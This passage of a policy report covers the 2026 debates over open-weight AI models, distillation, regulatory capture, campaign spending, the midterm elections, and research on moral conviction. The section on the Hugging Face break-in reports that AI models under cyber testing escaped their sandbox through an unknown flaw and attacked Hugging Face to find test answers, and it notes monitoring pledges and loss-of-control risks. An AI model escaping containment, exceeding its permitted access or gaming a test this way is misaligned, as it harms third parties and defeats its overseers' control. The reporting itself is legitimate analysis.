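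The overall figure is the wrong one to use for cyberattacks. Epoch AI found in October that the best open model, GLM-5.3, trailed closed models by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag at four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The House Homeland Security Committee cites a comparison by an American developer in which Zhipu's newest model roughly matched Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

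The estimated lag of open models also depends on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the public figures may understate the lag.

People use a short lag between closed and open models to support opposite policies. If an equivalent Chinese model will be available in three months, an American company gains little safety by keeping its weights private. But a short lag also leaves less time to prepare before dangerous abilities become available without enforceable safeguards. Suppose a closed developer gives a new model to security teams first, and they need five months to repair the weaknesses it finds. If open models catch up in six and a half months, the repairs are ready in time. If they catch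 up in three, attackers have two months to exploit the weaknesses that remain. In biology, where preparation might take three years, either lag would leave a gap of more than two years.

### Kimi K3 and the July letter

The dispute intensified after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot would publish the weights on July 27. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), American officials had considered restrictions in 2025, including putting Chinese developers on a trade blacklist called the Entity List and making American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Officials opposed to regulation blocked all the proposals, but some of those officials had since left, and Kimi K3 revived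 the idea. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

Officials then focused on distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable this way. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the administration supported open models and ordinary distillation but treated covert, industrial-scale distillation as theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions.

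Distillation matters to the debate over open release because, if Chinese developers depend on it, stopping it would leave their open models further behind. Amodei thinks distillation can bring them within a few months of the American frontier but not level with it. Mowshowitz thinks it explains a real part of Kimi K3's success, but far from all of it. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* notes that the model was much weaker in cybersecurity and mathematics than its scores on popular benchmarks suggested. That would be consistent with heavy distillation but does not prove it.

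On July 24 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, shared the letter in his first post on X. The signatories defended open weights and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and to address unlawful copying through targeted laws rather than restrict distillation in general. Nvidia's version had 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or SpaceX.

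OpenAI was probably not an original signatory of the letter but joined within about a day, although accounts differ. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* reported its signature on July 25. A list of 77 names published by IT-Online soon afterwards includes OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, but the accompanying article says OpenAI was among the companies lobbying for restrictions. Just Security writes that 179 companies signed before OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined, which cannot be right if the first three were already on the list of 77. By August 2 there were 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. The August version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), has about 270 signatories but is still dated July 24, which may have caused some of the confusion.

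A company could also sign the letter and still lobby against Chinese rivals. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* points out that the letter never mentions China. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for restrictions on Chinese competitors. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models have a role, and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework rather than an argument against openness.

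Anthropic did not sign. In the post of July 27, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like Anthropic from competition but would not stop criminals or foreign armies. Forlini doubts that anyone was disinterested, since all the companies weighing in had a commercial reason to oppose a ban.

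After the protests, the administration set aside sanctions and bans and focused on making American models more competitive. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). By mid-October, the administration had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation, though Anthropic had changed its products to make distillation harder (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). In November, officials were considering requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

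The chairmen of the two House committees wanted to go further. On November 20 they urged the government to ban Chinese models from federal systems and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Their report also called for an American alternative, because they accept that companies use Chinese models for good commercial reasons. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers on December 2 to preserve access to open models. At that point, American businesses could still use Chinese models, and the government had not decided how strongly to discourage their use.

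### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in on the day Moonshot announced Kimi K3, before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first gave the log to leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, Z.AI's open model, on the company's own machines. They finished in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside the company.

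Five days later OpenAI (2026) published its own account. It had been testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model could carry out cyberattacks, and had made them less likely to refuse. The models exploited an unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face in search of the answers to the test. OpenAI says its security team noticed the unusual activity itself, but other accounts credit Hugging Face with alerting the company. Hugging Face had begun containing the attack before the two teams spoke.

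Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model ready to run on their own machines before an attack. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further and argued that AI safety requires every defender to have broad access and cannot come from one company working in secret. OpenAI mainly concluded that safeguards must keep pace with capabilities. It promised stronger containment and monitoring, and added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its cyber capabilities. It also expects such incidents to become more common as capable models spread, which is a reason for caution about publishing weights.

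The incident supports part of each argument. Closed models carried out the attack, so keeping their weights private had not made them safe. An open model helped Hugging Face when closed ones would not. But Hugging Face needed a model without the usual restrictions, and a programme for vetted defenders could have provided one without giving it to everyone. Such a programme would have to admit people before an emergency, and smaller organisations might never get in.

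A model that doesn't refuse requests can help criminals as well as investigators. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the cyberattack or risky biology tasks. Hugging Face itself cautioned that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

### Why p(doom) is a poor guide

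Someone's estimate of existential risk doesn't reliably predict their view of open weights. Elon Musk's long-standing warnings about AI gave no reason to expect that his company SpaceX would join the July letter within days. However, a company's signature is weak evidence of what its leader believes, and SpaceX also had a practical interest because it had bought Anysphere, which built one of its coding models on a version of Kimi.

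Amodei also takes catastrophic risk seriously, but he opposed a ban and refused to sign. The two House chairmen want some bans, mainly because of concerns about cybersecurity and dependence on China.

One explanation is that publishing weights mostly creates a risk of misuse. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Someone who mainly fears that AI will escape its makers' control could therefore regard a closed laboratory as just as dangerous as open release. Someone who sees almost no chance of extinction might still oppose open release for fear that a person could use the model to engineer a virus.

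If a powerful model began to resist control, people might want to shut down every copy, which they could not do once its weights were published. Someone who expects such models soon therefore has a reason to oppose publishing them, even if past releases have done little harm. But the same person might also fear what a single company or government would do with sole control of such a model. An estimate of extinction risk isn't enough to determine which danger is worse.

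### Between publishing and withholding

Several proposals offer options between full release and secrecy. In one of these, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones by risk. If the risk would be acceptable even with the safeguards removed, the developer publishes the weights. If it would be tolerable only with controls, the developer can keep the model on its own servers, give selected researchers access, or release it in stages. If the model crosses a red line, for example in its ability to assist a biological attack, the developer suspends release. An open model would enter a stricter zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because the developer cannot add protections after releasing the weights.

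Ordinary evaluations test what a model does when people use it as its developer intended. For an open model, evaluators also need to find out what a skilled team could modify it to do, so the framework recommends testing modified versions before release. The decision to release would also depend on how well society could withstand an attack, so a model that is too dangerous to publish today might become acceptable once hospitals and software companies have improved their defences.

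The framework would also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the most capable closed models. A model that exceeds them would undergo the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one well below them would need only simple checks. This would spare most small developers the heavier testing, but as closed models improve, a model with a dangerous ability can fall far enough behind to need only simple checks, even though it is no less dangerous. A relative standard would therefore also need a fixed limit for the worst harms.

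Anthropic wants compulsory testing for cyber, biological and alignment risks in all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Sacks calls this "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts long delays and thinks American companies would suffer because China would not adopt the same rules (Fortune, 2026). But testing can be quick. For example, British and American government evaluators published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities on July 23, a week after the model's announcement and four days before the promised release of its weights. They found these capabilities significantly weaker than those of other frontier models. An initial check like this takes less time than trying to find out the most that modified versions could do.

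Sacks's argument about China also has at least one exception. Z.AI cited the danger of misuse when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more people gained access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after further safety evaluations. Z.AI did this voluntarily and helped write the framework that presents the release as an example, so the case is weak evidence of whether less willing developers would do the same.

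## Commercial interests, party politics and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks objects to compulsory testing partly because it would cause delays. His more serious charge is that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. This would be regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. If Sacks is right, the companies' warnings of catastrophe are poor evidence that AI is dangerous.

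### How the capture argument works

The argument has four steps:

1. Many of the costs of a safety rule are fixed. A company has to write risk assessments and hire auditors whether it has a thousand customers or a billion.
2. Fixed costs hurt small firms more. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue loses 0.04 percent of it, while a start-up with $40 million loses half.
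3. A large company may therefore gain more from the loss of competitors than it pays to comply.
4. Legislators are more likely to pass a costly rule if they fear a catastrophe, so the large company has a reason to exaggerate the danger.

Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reprints a September post in which Sacks applied this argument to Amodei and Altman. He wrote that their companies dominate the frontier, so they could slow down without anyone's permission if their unreleased models frightened them. He accused them of wanting a cartel, an approval process that would replace product liability, and evaluators to police competitors who were well behind. In October he criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, for treating any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond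 Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. The threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, and more companies will cross any fixed threshold as computing power gets cheaper.

The third step depends on how legislators write the rule. SB 53's revenue threshold, for example, places the main duties on large developers and spares start-ups. A law like that would not keep small competitors out, but it could still suit a large company if it replaced stricter rules.

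Sacks's suggestion that the leaders simply slow down also has a weakness. If two laboratories are level and only one slows down, it may lose customers to the other without making the world much safer. Both might prefer a law that slows them equally. But such a law would appeal both to a company that sincerely feared its own technology and to one that wanted to preserve its lead, so a company's request for the law does not reveal its motive.

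### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's chief executive knows about the accusation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that called for a slowdown, mentions that the company's support for regulation has brought charges of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture. On November 30 came a more detailed proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines five principles for legislation:

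- Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, not only before releasing it.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The government could block a release or stop training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the laboratories with access similar to an employee's.
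- A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. This is meant to keep people involved if AI begins to improve itself.
- Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

Amodei rejects a general pause as neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

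Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his explanation that large laboratories can absorb fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting. The article adds that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, particularly those that people can download and modify.

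Some of the plan's details count against the capture argument. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei asking Congress to keep companies liable for the harm they cause even if they have complied with the new law, and to let states pass stricter laws in most areas. A company seeking protection would probably ask for the opposite. Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, though this was a smaller sacrifice because OpenAI had recently delayed its own work.

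The plan also has critics who want more regulation. Mowshowitz supports risk reports and outside testing but doubts that either would have much effect, because a company could write a report that satisfied the law and revealed little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control and has a bill with Bernie Sanders that would do so. A ban on superintelligence would hurt Anthropic far more than a small start-up, so regulatory capture cannot explain why Casar and Sanders support one.

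### What a motive can show

A company's motive affects how much its warning should count as evidence, but not whether the warning is true. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is as dangerous as a company says. The company would issue its warning 90 percent of the time if the danger were real, and 60 percent of the time if it were not, because fear is good for business. After hearing the warning, the listener should estimate the probability of real danger at

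(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

If the same warning came from someone who would raise a false alarm only 10 percent of the time, the estimate would rise to 50 percent. The company's warning is therefore weak evidence of danger, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. The same reasoning applies to reassurance from a company that would lose money if governments acted.

Some people who warn about AI have much less to gain than Anthropic does. Geoffrey Hinton no longer works for Google, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic before accusing it of recklessness. VandeHei and Allen report that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models, which would not help their employers. Critics can still gain attention or a career from their warnings, but not a protected market. In the AI Impacts survey, researchers at universities and at companies gave the same median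 estimate of extinction risk. If commercial interest were the main source of the worry, researchers at companies should have given higher estimates.

### The same test for everyone else

Nvidia sells most of the AI industry its chips, so slower AI development could reduce its sales. Its head, Jensen Huang, thinks no company should ask the government for more AI regulation, according to The New York Times. Export controls affect Nvidia even more directly. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei's November essay supported three bills to tighten restrictions on advanced technology, including Nvidia's chips. Those bills would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so both companies have a commercial stake in export controls.

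Investors with shares in many young companies have good reason to oppose rules that impose fixed costs. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are such investors, and Sacks is a longtime venture investor. They may be right that heavy rules would crush start-ups, but their objections deserve the same scrutiny as Amodei's warnings.

A rule requiring companies to be able to withdraw a dangerous model would hurt developers of open-weight models most, because they could not comply. That gives them a reason to play down the risks of release. Meta, which has published many of its models' weights, set up its own political fund, partly to counter state regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

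Developers of closed models can gain from fear even without regulation, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. The Dossier, which makes the capture argument in defence of open models, says such talk helped promote Anthropic's stock market debut, but also that most of the "doomers" it attacks are sincere. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of sincerity.

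Philanthropic funders don't sell models, but they and the organisations they support would gain influence if the law relied on outside evaluators. Some also have personal ties to the industry. McQue points out that Holden Karnofsky, who founded the grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of the company and Dario Amodei's sister. Sacks says that METR, the best-known outside evaluator, is "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff". Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion article on a conservative site, goes much further and claims that Anthropic and its associates directly control the institutions that would carry out the plan. The ties do not prove control, but they are a good reason to disclose conflicts of interest and to have a public body choose the evaluators.

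Commercial interest does not always predict even one person's behaviour. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found the main political fund opposed to strict AI regulation. But on the day Amodei published the November plan, Brockman and Altman proposed that laboratories accept shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

### The White House Accord and the Paris Call

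Brockman also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026, along with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes the accord's four layers. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and make an independent board committee responsible for the whole system. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

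Basu reports that Amodei described the accord as only "a start", while Sacks said it showed companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. Both could welcome it because it did not settle their disagreement over whether the government should compel companies to do these things. The accord mentions future laws only as a possibility.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly and develop standards for the industry. If Congress later made those standards law, the largest companies would have written the rules for everyone else. Sacks had accused two of them of seeking something similar about two weeks earlier. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to set up the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year.

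France organised a similar commitment with different signatories. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, while Google, Meta, the United States and China did not. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord, whereas Microsoft's chief executive had attended the White House meeting without signing. Neither document would have required much of a signatory, so a company's choice of which to sign is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks AI is.

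### The fight over state laws

The federal government relied on voluntary promises, while states such as California, Colorado and New York passed laws. Much of the organised conflict among American policymakers is therefore about whether the federal government should pre-empt these laws.

A clause in a federal budget bill in May 2025 would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI regulations for ten years. Supporters wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that Amodei opposed the clause, arguing that AI would change too much in that time and that regulators could be left with no active oversight. He wanted a national transparency standard instead. The Senate removed the clause in July by 99 votes to 1, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

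The 99 senators who rejected the clause did not necessarily want strict AI laws. The clause would have blocked state laws without replacing them with federal rules, so a senator could reject it to protect children or defend states' rights without worrying about advanced AI.

In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page framework that would make the administration's approach permanent, according to *Understanding America's AI Action Plan, Part II* (2026), on the blog Tree of Woe. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that offered federal safety rules in return for pre-emption. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed. LawAI, a legal research institute, reports that she was persuaded by the announcement of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos.

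A company that wants light regulation gains from such a bargain if a weak federal law cancels strong state ones, while someone worried about catastrophe would accept pre-emption only if the federal law were at least as strong as the state laws. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic took the second position in June. By November Amodei was asking for federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, which states could exceed. Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models but would let federal law override state law on subjects such as deepfakes and labelling AI-generated content.

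### Rival campaign funds

In August 2025, a month after the Senate vote, Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman launched Leading the Future. It is a super PAC, a fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, responded with Public First, a network that supports stricter regulation. The figures below come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* and, for spending and results, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

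| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter rules for AI |
| Major donors | Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman | Anthropic |
| Raised before the election | $125 million | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

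*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) gives lower totals of $27.9 million for the industry's side and $44.4 million for groups that favour regulation. These figures count only independent spending that groups reported to the Federal Election Commission. The larger figure also includes spending by smaller groups that campaign against the political power of AI companies. On either count, supporters of regulation spent more.

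Technology donors also gave far larger sums that were not specifically for AI. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mostly to Republicans. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit. These donors also have interests in taxes, government contracts and cryptocurrency, so not all of this money should be counted as spending against AI regulation.

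The clearest contest between the two networks was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law, was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent $8 million against Bores, who lost despite $15 million in support from Public First. But the victory also hurt Leading the Future. It mobilised supporters of regulation, and Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after protests by OpenAI employees. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the fund received no new donations in the third quarter.

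### The November midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Each side's win count overstates what the results show about the power of AI money. Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarises an Intercept analysis which found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general elections. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that in competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency funds went to candidates who lost.

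Public First backed candidates from both parties. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost, as one would expect in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage cautions that the same applies to the groups that campaigned against AI companies' political influence. All eleven candidates they opposed lost, but most were Republicans.

Leading the Future also failed to secure the loyalty of a candidate it supported. It spent more than $2 million backing Byron Donalds, who won the Florida governorship as a Republican and then came out in favour of state AI regulation. A fund can still influence Congress without winning many races, because blocking a law is easier than passing one and may take only a few legislators who fear an expensive campaign against them.

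It is hard to say how much voters cared about AI. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56 percent called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI did not decide most people's votes outside some local contests. Both can be true, because a voter asked directly about AI may call it important and still vote mainly on something else.

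The strongest local reaction was against data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Opponents won 40 of 41 local ballot measures, by Gage's count. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that at least 21 of those measures were in Ohio and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval requirements. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping several Democrats win. People who vote against a data centre may be worried about their electricity bills and have no view on superintelligence, so their votes are weak evidence about p(doom).

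### Why the parties are divided

AI regulation involves several older disputes, including those over corporate power, states' rights, child safety and competition with China. A politician's usual allies can disagree about them.

Republicans are more visibly split. Trump and Sacks want rapid development, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has dismissed fears that AI could wipe out humanity. Senate leader John Thune favours a "light touch" but is helping to write a bipartisan bill for the riskiest models. Josh Hawley, a senator from Missouri, has opened a formal inquiry into the Hugging Face attack and sponsored a bill with the Democrat Dick Durbin to let people sue over harm caused by AI systems.

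The administration has also fought Republicans in the states. Joe Miller and Stephen Morris, in a Financial Times article carried in Arabic by Al Bayan, report that the party's allies in the White House spent the previous year obstructing AI safety bills in Republican-led states. Republican campaign groups received more than $600 million from technology donors. After the election, the Republican strategist Brendan Steinhauser said the party should send those donors back to Silicon Valley, and the Trump activist Amy Kremer complained that the party had bet on AI money and ignored its voters.

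Democrats also disagree among themselves. Casar wants to ban superintelligence, while Trahan was willing to negotiate over pre-emption. Jimmy Panetta of California, whom Leading the Future's Democratic arm supported with nearly $600,000, has concerns about AI but stresses American competitiveness. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries has called for "decisive action" without committing to specific restrictions.

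The midterms could make the issue more partisan. Gage observes that the safety movement's bet on Republicans mostly failed, while some of the groups that attack AI companies want Democrats to become the party that stands up to those companies. If donors and candidates conclude that regulation wins votes only for Democrats, opinions on AI may start to follow party lines.

### Voters agree more than their leaders do

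So far this partisan sorting is hard to find among the public. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults hold that view, including majorities in both parties, and only 8 percent think AI is developing too slowly. A 2025 Pew poll, cited by Gold, found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. Gallup found that year that 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, puts Republican support for safety rules at almost 80 percent.

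These polls show broad unease, but they do not measure support for a particular law. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast could be worried about jobs, children or extinction, and might oppose a licence for frontier models after hearing what it would cost.

Broad public agreement may not produce legislation either. Wiblin expects Democrats to hold 56 Senate seats and at least 250 in the House. They would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so they would have to win over eleven Republican senators and up to 40 representatives. Trump's opposition therefore matters more than the public's apparent agreement, unless Republicans come to fear their voters more than they fear him.

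Evidence about what policymakers believe is much thinner than evidence about researchers or voters. Saeri and colleagues' study of AI risk had only twelve participants who worked in government, too few to represent legislators and officials. Public statements are easier to find, but they come from the people who most want to be heard. For example, a September letter on the New York State Assembly's website says that coordinated slowing of AI development is probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe. A politician may sign such a letter out of conviction or because they know voters are uneasy.

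Votes and bills are not much better measures of belief. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, presents the midterms as a mandate for regulation, but a model's skill at cyberattacks first drew her to Obernolte's bill. A legislator could support the same bill because they fear human extinction, want to protect hospitals from hackers or have faced an opponent funded by technology donors.

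## Moral conviction and sacred values

A politician who supports a bill because of donors or polls has a reason to drop it when the money or the polls change, but someone who supports it because they think the alternative is morally wrong does not, and may be insulted by an offer of something in return for dropping it. Psychologists have studied this kind of commitment mostly in disputes over land, nature and medicine, and more recently in public attitudes to AI.

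### How a preference becomes a moral conviction

A moral conviction is an attitude that its holder regards as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference or calculation. Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021), in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, contrast it with tastes and conventions. People easily tolerate different tastes and accept that conventions vary. An American who would never drive on the left at home does not think the British are wrong to do so. But people with a moral conviction tend to think it holds everywhere, whatever the authorities say.

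Researchers measure moral conviction by asking people how much their feelings about an issue connect to their core moral beliefs. They cannot infer it from the topic, because two people may both oppose open-weight release, one because they expect misuse and the other as a matter of conscience. They also cannot infer it from the strength of an opinion, because someone can be certain of a view and consider it important without seeing it as moral. In a combined analysis of 21 political issues, people with stronger moral conviction were more likely to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50) and as valid for everyone (0.44).

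Moral convictions resist evidence partly because people experience them as facts. If someone experiences "it is wrong to build machines that could replace us" as a fact, a study showing that the machines would raise incomes does not address their objection. A ruling by a court or an expert panel also carries less weight with them. Skitka and colleagues add that people with strong moral convictions are less willing to compromise, less tolerant of those who disagree and less satisfied with procedures for settling the dispute. They are also more politically active, so their influence may be out of proportion to their numbers.

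Attitudes can gain or lose moral force over time. Smoking was once largely a matter of taste, but over several decades many people came to see it as a moral issue. Early American restrictions on abortion had more to do with doctors' wish to control medical practice than with morality.

Researchers disagree about what turns a position into a moral conviction or sacred value. According to *Cultural evolution in adaptive management of grassroots activism in BC, Canada*, the anthropologist Scott Atran thinks this happens when the position marks membership of a group that people identify strongly with and feel is under threat. Others attribute it to gut feelings or perceptions of harm, but Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, in *Attitude moralization*, conclude from two experiments and a field study that neither is a likely source. Campaigners may also contribute. The podcast Opinion Science describes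 2016 research in which merely seeing an opinion as morally relevant made it harder to change.

### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

A sacred value is one that its holder refuses to trade against ordinary goods such as money. In *Protected Values* (1997), Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca called these protected values and proposed that they are rules about actions rather than their consequences. Someone with a protected value for forests may therefore think destroying a small forest is as bad as destroying a large one. They may also refuse to buy shares in a logging company even if someone else will buy them and refusing saves no trees. An AI researcher may be following such a rule when they turn down a job at a frontier laboratory, knowing that it will hire someone equally good.

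Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000), in *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, studied how people react when someone else considers such a trade. They asked 228 people to judge Robert, a fictional hospital director. In some versions of the story, Robert could pay for a liver transplant for Johnny, a dying five-year-old, or spend the $1 million on equipment and salaries. This is a taboo trade-off, because it exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good. In other versions, Robert had one liver and two dying boys. Tetlock and colleagues call this a tragic trade-off, because both sides of it are sacred. The story also varied what Robert chose and how long the decision took. These are the average levels of outrage on a scale from 1 to 7:

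| Robert's choice | Decides quickly | Deliberates at length |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over another boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
| Another boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

People thought better of Robert for agonising over which of two lives to save. They thought worse of him for agonising over whether to save Johnny or a sum of money, even when he chose Johnny. A cost-benefit analysis of AI regulation also weighs lives against money, since it compares the chance of mass death with the cost of a rule. An official who published one could anger people whatever it recommended.

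People also disagree about which trades are taboo. In another experiment, Tetlock and colleagues asked student political activists about buying and selling things such as human organs, votes and adoption rights. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, but libertarians hardly objected. Only 12 libertarians took part, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

This work suggests three tests for a sacred value:

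- **Refusal of compensation.** The person rejects the trade however much they would get in return.
- **Insensitivity to consequences.** Their view stays the same when the benefit grows or the harm shrinks.
- **Outrage at the offer.** They are angry that anyone proposed the trade, and do not merely decline it.

A person can pass one of these tests without having a sacred value. Negotiators sometimes claim to hold an absolute principle to get a better price, and people may refuse compensation because they do not expect the other side to pay.

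### Many absolute refusals soften

People also overstate how absolute their values are. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 49 people to imagine they were regulators deciding whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat. The possible harms included fatal allergic reactions and the extinction of wild species. Some participants said they would not accept any chance of a particular harm. Yet when the wheat was certain to bring a benefit, they approved it in 43 percent of cases if the chance of that harm was 1 in 10 million, and in about 8 percent if the chance was 1 in 10.

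In another experiment, participants had to cut one of two government programmes that they had said should never be cut. They usually did not think it immoral to cut either one. Asking people to think of exceptions to their protected values had less effect. Fifty students could name an exception to about half of the values they had called absolute, but they withdrew only 10 percent of their original answers.

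Insensitivity to consequences may also depend on how researchers measure it. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* compared two ways of measuring preferences. With one, people with protected values paid less attention to quantities, as in earlier studies. But the findings as a whole cast doubt on some properties that researchers had attributed to such values.

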